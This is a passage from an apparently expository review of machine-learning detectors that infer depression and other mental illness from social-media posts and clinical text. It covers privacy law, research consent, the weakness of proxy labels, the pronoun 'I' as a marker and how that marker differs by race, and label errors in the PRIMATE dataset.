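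Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, goes much further. It covers information about a person's mental health that a company infers from other data, explicitly including inferences by algorithms and machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it is necessary for a service the person has requested. People can ask whether a company holds health data about them, see it, learn who received it and have it deleted, and they can sue over violations.

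The Act doesn't protect people acting as employees, and it exempts government agencies and the contractors that process data for them, so Washington's Vancouver school district can use Gaggle without following it. The Act's definition of personal information also excludes material that people have lawfully made available to the general public. A company could argue that this exempts a public post, though the student could reply that the inferred depression was never public.

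Suppose a platform in Seattle flags the student's private messages. The student could demand that the platform disclose the label, list the companies that received it, and delete both the label and the messages used to infer it. The Act would not entitle the student to learn which sentence caused the flag, and neither would HIPAA or the FTC's rules. In a state without such a law, the student might have to rely on the platform's privacy policy.

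### Research without consent

American researchers can often study public posts without asking permission. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, applies when researchers interact with people or use private information that identifies them, and reading public posts often involves neither. Even if the posts identify their authors, research that uses only publicly available information can be exempt. Researchers could therefore obtain many of the datasets behind depression detectors without a full ethics review or consent from the people who wrote the posts.

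In *Participant Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Fiesler and Proferes surveyed Twitter users and found that few had known researchers could use their public tweets. Most thought researchers should need permission, but their answers also depended on the kind of study and how researchers handled the tweets.

In *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues identified gaps in ethics oversight, doubts about the validity of data and predictions, and risks to the people affected, including misuse by unaccountable actors. These problems reinforce each other. The exemption from ethics review depends on whether the post is public, but the label researchers infer from it is new information that the poster never published and that may be wrong. When an ethics board does review a study, under the Common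 Rule it should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings among the risks. A board might therefore check that a dataset is secure without considering that an employer could later use the detector to reject applicants.

Asking for consent has drawbacks too. Researchers can't easily contact thousands of pseudonymous users, and people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Telling someone that a study has classified them as possibly suicidal could also distress them. But consent has a scientific benefit, because participants can fill in a PHQ-9 or share a diagnosis. Researchers using existing collections of posts can at least restrict access to the data and paraphrase quotations so that nobody can find the author with a search engine.

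In the EU, a study of identifiable public posts must still comply with the GDPR. Article 9 has an exception for research, but it requires a basis in law and safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Researchers may not have to inform each author if doing so would take disproportionate effort.

A European who finds their post in a dataset can ask the university for a copy of their data and object to its use, though national law may limit both rights for research. An American can ask the researchers to remove the post, but researchers running an exempt study usually have no legal duty to agree. Deleting the original post doesn't remove it from copies of the dataset that other teams have already downloaded.

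## Testing detectors on diagnosed patients

The clearest test of whether detectors trained on proxy labels can recognise patients dates from 2019 and concerns schizophrenia, a psychotic illness, rather than depression. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues trained detectors on three proxy labels that were common in the field, then tested them on posts by people whom clinicians had assessed. All three detectors were less accurate than a program that called everybody a patient.

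### Three stand-ins for a diagnosis

The loosest proxy was following a Twitter account. The team took 861 followers of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers and counted them all as having the illness, as an earlier study had done with the followers of a similar account. Such an account also attracts relatives, nurses and other charities.

For the next proxy, the team found 412 people who had tweeted in 2014 that they had schizophrenia, and removed unsuitable examples by hand. For the strictest proxy, two psychiatrists read the disclosures of 635 people who had reported a diagnosis, along with the ten posts before each disclosure and the ten after. They judged 153 of the disclosures genuine. The controls were random Twitter users who had never mentioned schizophrenia, matched on language and on numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed.

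The 88 patients, aged 15 to 35, came from the psychiatric departments of a large American health system and its partners. Clinicians had diagnosed them using a structured interview based on DSM-5. The patients and 55 healthy volunteers agreed to share their Facebook or Twitter archives. Ernala and colleagues trained a fourth detector on the archives of 68 patients and 46 volunteers and kept those of the other 20 patients and nine volunteers for the final test.

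The proxy detectors were linear models like the one described earlier. Their inputs were the TF-IDF values of common words and phrases, along with scores from LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as anger and anxiety.

| Label used in training | Accuracy on its own kind of data | Accuracy in the final test | Patients found, out of 20 | Volunteers wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
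| Follows a support account | 0.89 | 0.21 | 2 | 5 |
| Reports a diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.48 | 12 | 7 |
| Reports a diagnosis that psychiatrists found genuine | 0.80 | 0.55 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed by clinicians | 0.72 | 0.76 | 14 | 1 |

Labelling all 29 people as patients would have given an accuracy of 0.69. The follower detector had seemed the best of the four, but its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.20 in the test on patients. This means that in four out of five pairings of a patient with a healthy volunteer, it gave the volunteer the higher score.

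With so few people, the test can distinguish only large differences from chance. A detector that guessed at random would get an AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95 per cent of tests this size. The self-report detector (0.38) and the psychiatrist-checked one (0.51) both fall in that range. Ernala and colleagues conclude that clinical appraisal makes self-reports a better proxy, which is plausible, but in this test the psychiatrist-checked detector found only three more patients than the self-report one and wrongly flagged one more volunteer.

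### Why the scores fell

The follower detector had learned the vocabulary of people interested in mental health. The words "mental", "health", "illness", "stigma" and "care" all raised its score, while swear words lowered it. Its errors included flagging a volunteer who had mentioned mental health in passing and missing a patient who swore a lot. The psychiatrist-checked detector missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

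People who announce a diagnosis on a public account aren't typical of everyone with that diagnosis. Most of the patients had private accounts and, unlike the Twitter users, didn't disclose their illness or look for support online. Some of the Twitter users may also have diagnosed themselves or not been in treatment. The psychiatrists could filter out jokes, but they had no medical history to check the users' claims against.

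The result is also harder to interpret because all the proxy data came from Twitter, while 99 per cent of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues checked whether language on the two platforms was equivalent by comparing word vectors, lists of numbers that represent how people use words. They accepted similarities of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. But when they later used a similar measure to compare the followers' tweets with the patients' posts, they treated a similarity of 0.907 as evidence of a gap. By that standard, the volunteers' language also differed between platforms, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from applying a detector trained on Twitter to Facebook posts.

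Unlike the others, the fourth detector was trained and tested on people from the same study, so the mixture of platforms was the same in training and testing. Facebook supplied the archives of 83 per cent of the patients but only 58 per cent of the volunteers, so a detector could gain some accuracy just by recognising Facebook data. Its score of 0.76 is therefore probably higher than it would be on patients from another hospital. The experiment gives good reason to distrust proxy labels, but it can't show how much of the loss they caused, or whether a depression detector would lose as much.

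### Facebook posts and hospital records

*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) identified depression from patients' medical records instead of proxies taken from social media. Researchers approached 11,224 people in the emergency department of an American city hospital. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their medical records and social-media data, and 1,175 of them managed to log in to Facebook. The team found 114 people whose records contained a code for depression and who had written at least 500 words on Facebook before the code first appeared. It matched each of them with five patients who had no such code, which gave a sample of 683 people.

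The detector used only what people had written before the date of their diagnosis, or before the same date for their matched controls. Its AUC was 0.69. Age, sex and race alone gave 0.57, and the hour and day of posting gave 0.54, which is barely better than guessing. Knowing that the student in the earlier example posted at four in the morning would have been almost no use to this detector.

Posts written closer to the diagnosis were more useful. Among 307 people who had written enough throughout, posts from the six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, but posts from three to nine months before gave only 0.62, which is a weak early warning. The timing is also measured from when a doctor recorded depression, which may be long after it began, since people can be ill for a long time before they see anyone.

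Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude that the detector was about as accurate as screening questionnaires, but they did not give their patients a questionnaire. They took figures from an earlier study by Noyes and colleagues, which compared two short screening instruments with the insurance claims of 1,551 elderly adults. Noyes's team used the questionnaires as the standard and measured how well the claims matched them. Eichstaedt's team used the claims as the standard instead, so every disagreement counted as a questionnaire error, even where the claims were wrong. Kroenke and colleagues found that the PHQ-9 questionnaire agreed closely with interviews, so a detector that equals a questionnaire when both are judged by billing codes could still be much less accurate than it when both are judged by interviews.

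The diagnostic codes are also only a rough guide to who is depressed. Eichstaedt and colleagues note that a code could record a patient's own account of past depression, and many depressed patients never get a code. Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo (2025) report in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* that unaided diagnosis in primary care has a sensitivity of about 50 per cent and a specificity of 81 per cent. Interviews are also imperfect. In the DSM-5 field trials, repeat assessments of the same patients agreed only weakly on major depression, with a kappa of roughly 0.20 to 0.39. A detector therefore cannot agree with a diagnosis much more reliably than clinicians agree with each other.

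Many of the words that predicted a diagnosis seemed to describe symptoms, such as crying, loneliness and feeling tired. But of the topics the team describes, the strongest predictor was a group of words such as "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". People with depression visit emergency departments more often, but frequent patients also give doctors more chances to record a depression code, so the detector may partly have identified people who see doctors often.

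*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, a 2019 study of 999 patients, supports this suspicion. Facebook language improved on predictions from demographic data for 18 of 21 groups of diseases, and it worked particularly well for diabetes as well as for depression, anxiety and psychoses. Few people write about their blood sugar on Facebook, but posts can predict a diagnosis without describing symptoms if they reflect things associated with it, such as a person's income, neighbourhood or family life.

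Results for schizophrenia improved when researchers worked with patients from the start. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (2020) used Facebook data from people with clinically confirmed diagnoses. Its algorithms identified schizophrenia-spectrum and mood disorders more than a year before the first psychiatric hospitalisation, and some differences between patients and healthy volunteers grew as hospitalisation approached.

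### Most labels still come from the platforms

The shortage of diagnosed participants has continued. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 journal articles published since January 2021. In 104, the labels came from communities, keywords, hashtags or users' self-descriptions. Another 19 combined software with human checking, seven used questionnaires and only six used clinical or administrative records.

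About 10 per cent of the studies reviewed by He and colleagues took their labels from questionnaires or records, compared with about 20 per cent of the 75 studies in the older review by Chancellor and De Choudhury. The decline may not be real, because the reviews sorted studies differently and He and colleagues left out conference papers, but there is no sign of an improvement. He and colleagues conclude that high scores in this literature mostly show how well software can separate groups defined by proxy labels. They think the detectors are easiest to defend when used to track trends in whole communities.

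Proxy labels also seem to produce better scores. Phiri and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47 between prediction and depression in studies that used a questionnaire or diagnostic framework, and 0.72 in the others. If half the people in each study were labelled depressed, those correlations would correspond to AUCs of about 0.78 and 0.93. Studies of private platforms such as Facebook had an average correlation of 0.37, against 0.67 for public ones. These differences would be expected if forum members are easier to recognise than depressed people, but the studies differed in many other ways, and only five used private platforms, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

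A newer model doesn't solve this problem. In *Algorithmic Classification of Psychiatric Disorder–Related Spontaneous Communication Using Large Language Model Embeddings*, Shewcraft, Schwarz and Micsinai Balan (2025) used a language model with seven billion parameters to turn some 37,000 Reddit posts into lists of numbers. A second algorithm used those numbers to predict which of seven mental-health forums each post came from, with an AUC of 0.95. Shewcraft and colleagues present the work as a step towards distinguishing psychiatric disorders.

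Shewcraft and colleagues removed posts that contained obvious clues, such as "bipolar" in the bipolar forum. Their lists of forbidden words did not include the names of medicines, though, and a post that mentions lithium is much easier to match to its forum. Nobody in the data posted in more than one of the forums, so a person with both depression and anxiety counted as having only the condition they chose to write about. The researchers themselves call for tests on people with clinically confirmed diagnoses.

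Some dataset builders now label users more strictly. *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset covering seven disorders, uses a language model to find posts that mention a diagnosis, prescribed medication or treatment, or that directly disclose an illness. One such post is enough to label the user, but joining an online topic community does not count as evidence. This is a clear improvement on counting followers, but the posts resemble the self-reports that did no better than guessing in Ernala's test. Disclosures by family members also count, so the problem of the student's sister could recur unless the software can identify whose illness the post describes.

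*How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) is more cautious. It treats the language of Reddit posts about eight conditions as an expression of distress and does not try to predict who is ill.

A detector can also score well and still fail for reasons unrelated to diagnosis. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes a symptom detector with an F1 of about 0.9 on data like its training set. When the researchers applied it to ordinary tweets, it labelled sports banter as symptoms of depression with high confidence. A fan who writes "Hopeless again, can't watch any more of this", for example, may be describing the team's defence. The detector had been trained only on sentences that contained symptoms, so it had not learned to recognise text without them.

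### Language models against questionnaires and interviews

Recent tests of language models use better measures of distress, but the text they analyze is often much more revealing than a social-media post. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) studied users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. The users had filled in a PHQ-9 before their first conversation. The researchers fine-tuned an open model to estimate their scores from a week of chat, then tested it on 422 people who were not in the training data.

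The estimates were off by an average of four points on the 27-point scale. At the usual cut-off of 10, the AUC was 0.88, the sensitivity 92 per cent and the specificity 64 per cent. The positive predictive value was 91 per cent, but flagging everyone would have given 80 per cent, because that share of the people in the test scored 10 or more. If the sensitivity and specificity were the same in a population where 5 per cent were above the cut-off, only about 12 per cent of flags would be correct.

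The model was weakest with people who had few symptoms. It placed one of the 29 users with minimal depression in the right band and rated most of the others as mild or moderate. Some of the questionnaire answers may have been wrong. When another language model compared a sample of conversations with the scores, it found direct contradictions in 10 per cent of the sample and in a third of the cases scored as minimal.

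Public posts usually reveal less about the writer's mood than a week of conversation with a chatbot built to ask about it. Tieleman and colleagues list earlier studies in which Facebook posts correlated with PHQ-9 scores at only 0.36 and 0.39, compared with 0.67 for the chatbot conversations in their own study. In one of the Facebook studies, the result differed sharply by race. A study of Instagram found an AUC of 0.63 from users' own text and 0.73 when it added their followers' comments, which fits Facebook's experience that worried friends provide useful information.

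Even these modest correlations can partly reflect users' age and gender. In *Head versus heart* (2022), a BERT model's predictions from Facebook posts had a correlation of 0.31 with depression scores, while predictions from age and gender alone reached 0.25. Combining the two raised the correlation only to 0.32. The model may largely have been inferring age and gender from the posts.

Interviews provide a stricter standard. In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of 126 structured clinical interviews. They fine-tuned a BERT model to predict each interview's ratings on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, which scores each symptom from 0 to 6. According to Tieleman and colleagues, the average error was between 0.7 and 1.0 points per symptom. That is a good result, but the interviewer had already asked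 about each symptom.

Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, had a model extract readable factors from 186 interview transcripts and combined them in a linear formula to estimate PHQ-8 scores (PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts). The estimates were off by 2.9 points on average. Tieleman and colleagues cite research showing that many detectors built on the same transcripts got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted prompts. It isn't clear whether this affects Lee's method, but because its factors are readable, a developer can check whether they come from the patient's answers.

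In a hospital study, *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) tested models on sentences completed by 1,064 psychiatric patients rather than on social-media posts. The models detected clinically significant depression with an AUC above 0.7, and answers about how the patients saw themselves were especially useful. The prompts were designed to draw out such thoughts, and all the patients were already in psychiatric care.

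Detectors built on clinical data still need tests in other places. Trelles and colleagues examined 20 such models for depression, most with SHAP explanations. Only one had any external or multisite validation, and that was partial.

### A faithful description of the wrong group

The detectors in Ernala's experiment were about as easy to explain as a detector can be, because anyone could read their weights. If the follower detector flagged the nursing student and listed "mental", "health" and "care", the explanation would be grounded and faithful, but only as a description of someone who writes like the followers of a schizophrenia charity. A reader who saw only the label "schizophrenia" would take those words as evidence of illness.

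A developer could have spotted this problem from the word list, because one of the words that raised the score was "mhchat", a hashtag for discussions about mental health that few psychiatrists would consider a symptom. The psychiatrist-checked detector is more worrying because its list looks right. It gave weight to "alone", "cry", "die", "hard" and "sorry", which a clinician could easily accept as signs of distress, but it flagged eight of the nine healthy volunteers.

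The detector trained on patients had a much odder list of words, with "pray", "angel", "burning", "lifetime" and "attack" near the top. Some of them probably ranked high only because the sample was small, but this was the only one of the four detectors that clearly did better than guessing. Readers who chose a detector by how sensible its explanations looked would have picked the one that flagged nearly everybody.

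LIME, SHAP and quoted evidence spans share a limitation when the detector was trained using forum membership as the label. They can show that "awake till four" raised the student's score, but the score may measure how much the student writes like members of a depression forum. Prompting a language model without labelled examples avoids some of this problem, but developers who choose the prompt that scores best on forum data are still selecting for the ability to recognise forum members. A clinician who sees "alone, cry, sorry" beside a flag therefore also needs to know where the training labels came from and how often the detector was right about people with a diagnosis.

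## First-person pronouns as a sign of depression

A model's weight on the word "I" is one of the easiest explanations to check, because a clinician can count the pronouns in a post in a few seconds. Psychologists also have a theory of why depressed people would use more of them. The theory has some support, but the sign is weak, and in one large American sample it indicated depression in White users but not in Black users.

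### Self-focused attention

According to the theory of self-focused attention, depressed people attend more to their inner state than to their surroundings. They dwell on negative thoughts and feelings, which prolongs or deepens their low mood. If the theory is right, they should also talk about themselves more, so researchers count "I", "me", "my", "mine" and "myself" as an easy way to measure self-focus.

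*A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (2017) pooled 21 correlations from 3,758 people and found an average of 0.13. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019), which combined data on 4,754 people from six laboratories, found a correlation of 0.10. Both correlations are small. If half of a group were depressed and the correlation were 0.13, someone comparing the pronoun counts of one depressed and one non-depressed member, each chosen at random, would correctly pick the depressed one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

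The link also depends on what people are writing about. The study of six laboratories found no link in impersonal writing. Where it found one, the link shrank substantially after the researchers accounted for negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel bad. They therefore suggest treating "I" as a sign of proneness to distress rather than of depression in particular. In *Me, myself, and I*, people recalled good and bad memories. Among patients with major depression, the number of pronouns in the bad memories was unrelated to the severity of the depression (a correlation of −0.03), though the two were related in the study's two other groups.

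### A weight of +4.11

*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) presents an anxiety detector in which the rate of first-person pronouns has the largest weight. The detector reduces each post to 13 numbers. Six measure how positive, negative or subjective the wording is, two count first-person singular pronouns, and five describe the form of the text, such as its length and punctuation. A logistic regression, the kind of linear model described earlier, turns these numbers into a score.

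The 13 numbers have different units, so Utsa first converts each one to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the training posts. The pronoun rate has the largest weight, +4.11, followed by neutral wording at −2.65.

The invented student's post about the guitar has three first-person words out of 29 ("my" twice and the "I" in "I've"), or 10.3 per 100 words. Suppose that training posts average 6 per 100 with a standard deviation of 4, and that everything else about the post is average and adds nothing:

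(10.3 − 6) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.09

4.11 × 1.09 ≈ 4.5

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose that the student was typing in a hurry and wrote this instead:

> Awake till four again. Guitar hasn't left its case since March, dropped out of the climbing club. Sister can't sleep either, cries most nights.

Deleting the three pronouns reduces the pronoun rate to zero and the rescaled value to −1.5, and the score falls to 0.002, although the student has reported exactly the same things. One of the deleted pronouns was the "my" in "my sister", which the detector had counted as attention to the self.

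### What the anxiety detector learned

Utsa trained and tested the detector on 286,994 Reddit posts. Half came from forums such as r/Anxiety and r/socialanxiety, and half from general forums such as r/AskReddit and r/CasualConversation. The labels are therefore proxies, like those that did so badly on Ernala's patients. On posts held back for testing, the detector had an accuracy of 90 per cent, an F1 of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.95. It found 86 per cent of the anxiety-forum posts and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the others. Utsa considers this precise enough for large-scale screening, but if only 5 per cent of posts came from anxiety forums, about 42 per cent of the flags would be correct.

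A detector's results can be inflated if it recognises the writing style of people whose posts were in its training data. To prevent this, Utsa put all of each person's posts in the same part of the data. But the control posts lacked consistent user identifiers, so it is hard to see how this could have worked for that half. This flaw probably matters little, because splitting the posts at random raised F1 by only about 0.7 points.

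Utsa concludes that the detector had learned about self-focus, not vocabulary, but the check on disorder words is weak support for this. Words such as "anxiety", "panic" and the names of common medicines appeared in 72 per cent of the anxiety posts and 0.7 per cent of the controls. When Utsa replaced them with a neutral marker and retrained the detector, F1 fell only from 0.893 to 0.887. A large fall was unlikely, because none of the 13 inputs records whether a post contains the word "anxiety". Masking the word could affect the score only indirectly, through the measures of sentiment and length.

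The masking test also doesn't rule out a difference in subject between the two sets of forums. People post in an anxiety forum to describe their own troubles, while r/AskReddit consists largely of questions to strangers, such as "What's the worst meal you've ever been served?" A count of "I" would separate personal stories from questions even if none of the posters were distressed. Using I-counts alone, the detector reached an F1 of 0.87, which is suspiciously high for a sign that is barely better than chance in the psychological studies. Utsa accepts that topic differences may remain. A stricter test would use control posts from forums about back pain or divorce, where people also write about their own problems.

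Utsa looked for the same signs in transcripts of clinical interviews with 35 people, 17 of whom had high scores on the PHQ-8. Nine of the 12 features that could be compared differed in the same direction as on Reddit, but only three, all measures of sentiment, differed significantly in both the interviews and the Reddit posts. High-scoring interviewees used more first-person pronouns, but the difference could have been due to chance. A sample of 35 could easily miss a moderate difference, and the questionnaire measures depression rather than anxiety, so the interviews neither confirm nor refute the pronoun sign.

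Utsa detected anxiety after three posts, with an F1 of 0.88, but its comparison group was odd. It had no way to follow control users over time, so it made artificial ones by joining posts that may have come from different people.

### Reading the weight

The coefficient of +4.11 means that a post with a pronoun rate one standard deviation higher has about 61 times the predicted odds of depression, if the other inputs stay the same. The same coefficient applies to every post, so anyone can calculate how deleting a pronoun would change the score. The explanation is faithful in the strict sense, because the pronouns did produce that part of the score.

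The model estimates the odds that a post came from an anxiety forum, not the odds that its author has an anxiety disorder. Utsa adjusted the scores to match the observed frequencies, so roughly nine in ten posts in the data with a score of 0.9 came from an anxiety forum. The weight on first-person pronouns also doesn't distinguish "I panicked again" from "I love my new bike", though the sentiment inputs will give the two posts different scores.

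A linear model is easy to calculate by hand, but some of its other weights can mislead a reader who takes them one at a time. Three of the sentiment inputs are the proportions of positive, negative and neutral wording in the post. These add up to 1, so one can't change while the other two stay the same, and their weights can't be read in the usual way, as the effect of changing one input alone. The pronoun rate has a milder version of this problem because the detector also uses a raw pronoun count, with a weight of +0.52.

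### The same word in Black and White users' posts

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested first-person pronouns as a sign of depression in 868 American Facebook users, half of them Black and half White, matched on age and gender. The participants filled in a PHQ-9 and agreed to share their status updates. Three-quarters were women, and the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4, in the mild range.

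Across the whole sample, people with higher depression scores used "I" more, as in earlier studies. When the researchers separated participants by race, the pattern held only for White participants. Black participants used "I" more often overall, but those with severe symptoms used it no more than those with none. The researchers checked whether Black participants varied too little in their use of "I" for a link to appear, and found a similar spread in both groups.

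The results for negative words also differed by race. Of 23 clusters of negative words linked to depression in the full sample, five were associated with depression severity in White participants but not in Black participants. These clusters included words for worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider.

The team then trained models on each group separately to predict PHQ-9 scores from posts, and tested each model on both groups. One kind was a linear model based on words, phrases, word categories and topics. The other used the numbers BERT produces to represent text. The table gives the correlations between predicted and reported scores.

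| Model and training group | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Linear model, Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT-based model, White users | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT-based model, Black users | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Even when the detector was trained entirely on Black users' posts, the correlation for Black users was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in their scores. Training on more people from the group a detector fails is the usual remedy for bias. A shortage of text doesn't explain the gap, since Rai and colleagues had a median of about 12,600 words from each Black participant and 14,300 from each White one.

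### Why the models failed

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black individuals, or may show in ways they didn't measure, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech. They also suggest that culture may explain the pronoun finding, because European Americans may tend to think of the self as independent, while Black Americans may hold two models of the self at once. Rai told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, that stigma may also keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media, or that a model may need more data to learn the patterns.

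The suggestion that Black people's language shows no signs of depression drew two published replies. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argued that the result may have more to do with Facebook than with Black people. Posts there are public, and people who face racism have extra reasons to keep an illness private. They might use quite different language with a therapist or in a text message. De Freitas also pointed out that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and that newer models have been trained on far more of what people write online.

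*Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024) questions the study's results because the models trained on Black users did better on White users, whereas models usually do best on the kind of people they were trained on. Wang also complained that the study left out details such as the sizes of the training and test sets. He added that fine-tuning BERT usually works better than feeding its pretrained embeddings into a regression, which is what the team did.

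With some 430 people in each group, the difference between correlations of 0.13 and 0.20 that troubled Wang could easily be chance. It could also arise if both groups share some signs of depression that are weaker in Black users' posts, because even a poorly trained model would then find them more easily in White users' posts. But the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is much too large to be chance. Wang's point about fine-tuning is stronger, and it means a better model might still find something.

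Although they were matched on age and gender, the two groups may also have differed in income, education, region or what they use Facebook for, and any of these could affect how people write about themselves. The depression scores came from a questionnaire rather than an interview. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, says in Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* that such questionnaires may work less well for some groups, such as Black men. Rai and colleagues cite two studies in which the PHQ-9 measured depression in the same way across racial groups, so the questionnaire is less likely to explain the whole gap.

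### Interviews with Black participants

Nobody seems to have repeated the Facebook comparison with new participants. The nearest test since then is in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025), which used clinical interviews. It compared a fine-tuned language model with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model prompted with a few labelled examples. Both models judged from a transcript whether the speaker was depressed according to the PHQ-8.

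The fine-tuned model identified 71 per cent of the depressed White participants, 46 per cent of the depressed Black participants and none of the depressed Hispanic participants. GPT-4o-mini did best on Black participants. With one example in the prompt, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.84 for Black participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants.

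If that result is right, Black participants' depression does show in their words, at least when an interviewer encourages them to talk, and De Freitas's point about the setting looks stronger. But the interviews included only nine depressed Black participants and three depressed Hispanic ones. Misjudging one more depressed Black participant would lower the sensitivity for that group by 11 percentage points, so the ranking of the groups could easily change in another sample.

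Junias and colleagues also tried to make the fine-tuned model fairer. One method penalised differences between the groups during training. It nearly equalised sensitivity, at 98 to 100 per cent in every group, but judging by the balanced accuracies, it did so by flagging most participants, including about 85 per cent of those who weren't depressed. A method that concentrated on the worst-served group did better. It raised sensitivity to 74 per cent for Black participants but lowered it to 63 per cent for White participants. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to treat people equally made no consistent difference to the racial gaps.

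### Languages that leave out "I"

In many languages the pronoun is optional, so a program that counts pronouns would miss some first-person statements. A Turkish speaker, for example, can say "I can't sleep" in one word, *uyuyamıyorum*, with the "I" in the ending.

Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues (2026), in *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, counted first-person verb endings as well as pronouns. They asked 445 patients aged 10 to 18 at three Turkish psychiatric clinics to complete sentences such as "I wish I…" and compared the answers with scores on a depression questionnaire. First-person reference had no relation to depression (a correlation of −0.01), while negative words had a correlation of 0.35. The first-person count did rise when patients answered questions about themselves, so it measured self-reference to some extent.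 However, the format may have hidden a pronoun effect, because the opening of each sentence largely determines whom the answer is about.

Results in Chinese are mixed. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling*, followed 82 clients through 735 online counselling sessions. Clients used "I" about equally often however depressed or anxious they were, but used more negative words when they felt worse. The researchers suggest that clients don't need to emphasise themselves in counselling because the conversation is already about them. They had also screened out people with serious disorders, which may have weakened any link between pronouns and distress. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, found that students with symptoms used more first-person pronouns, but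 only when recalling bad memories.

*Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that pronouns contributed little to its depression model for Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. It noted that depressed users often leave out the subject, and that Chinese speakers sometimes say "I" to show closeness to the listener. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between first-person pronouns and depression in Korean, which also often omits the pronoun, but all its participants had bipolar disorder, which could also explain the result. By contrast, German normally requires the pronoun, as English does, and *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found that young people with psychiatric symptoms used "I" more in messages to krisenchat, a German counselling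 service.

Grammar can't fully explain why the link between pronouns and depression varies between groups, because Rai's Black and White participants all wrote in English. Negative words seem to be a more consistent sign of depression across languages than pronouns are, but some of them also failed to indicate depression in Black Facebook users.

### A correct explanation of a useless sign

Suppose a clinic buys a linear detector trained mainly on White Americans' posts, with a large positive weight on "I". Two of its patients, one Black and one White, write posts with the same pronoun rate. The detector adds the same amount to both scores and gives the same faithful explanation for each. If Rai's findings apply to these patients, the pronouns are weak evidence of depression in the White patient and no evidence in the Black patient.

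The detector would make two kinds of error with Black patients. It would wrongly flag some who are well, because Black patients use "I" more overall. It would also fail to distinguish depressed patients from the rest, because their use of "I" doesn't rise with their symptoms. The clinic could correct the first error by comparing Black patients only with one another, but no threshold would fix the second.

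A clinician could check every pronoun and redo the arithmetic without finding the fault. To find it, developers have to compare the scores with questionnaires or diagnoses separately for each group, whether their model is transparent or opaque.

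## Who labels the symptoms: the PRIMATE dataset re-examined

Researchers usually grade an explanation that names symptoms by comparing it with labels people have given to the same posts. If those labels are wrong, a detector can score well by repeating the mistakes. Some labels seem to be wrong in PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 posts from the Reddit forum r/depression_help. When a clinical psychology intern reread some of the posts, most of those labelled with a loss of interest or pleasure showed no sign of it.

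### Crowd workers and nine questions

*Learning to Automate Follow-up Question Generation using Process Knowledge for Depression Triage* (Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the PRIMATE dataset, built for a chatbot that would ask people about their depression. To avoid repeating questions, the chatbot had to identify which PHQ-9 questions a person's post already answered. Five crowd workers marked each post "yes" or "no" for each of the nine questions.

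The five annotators' agreement was initially 0.67, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people. Mental-health professionals then reviewed the labels and suggested improvements, after which agreement rose to 0.85. That is high, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the annotators could share a mistaken idea of a symptom.

An annotated sample in the paper suggests that the workers read the posts loosely. They marked sudden crying and a feeling of heaviness as answering the question about interest and pleasure, and being unable to afford therapy as a sign of feeling like a failure.

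Gupta and colleagues trained a BERT model on the labels. Its predictions correlated with the labels at up to 0.70 for suicidal thoughts, but at no more than 0.19 for loss of interest. They concluded that the model could not learn the relevant cues. Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, suspected instead that the labels were at fault, partly because larger models did no better on loss of interest than the small model DistilBERT.

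### One post under two schemes

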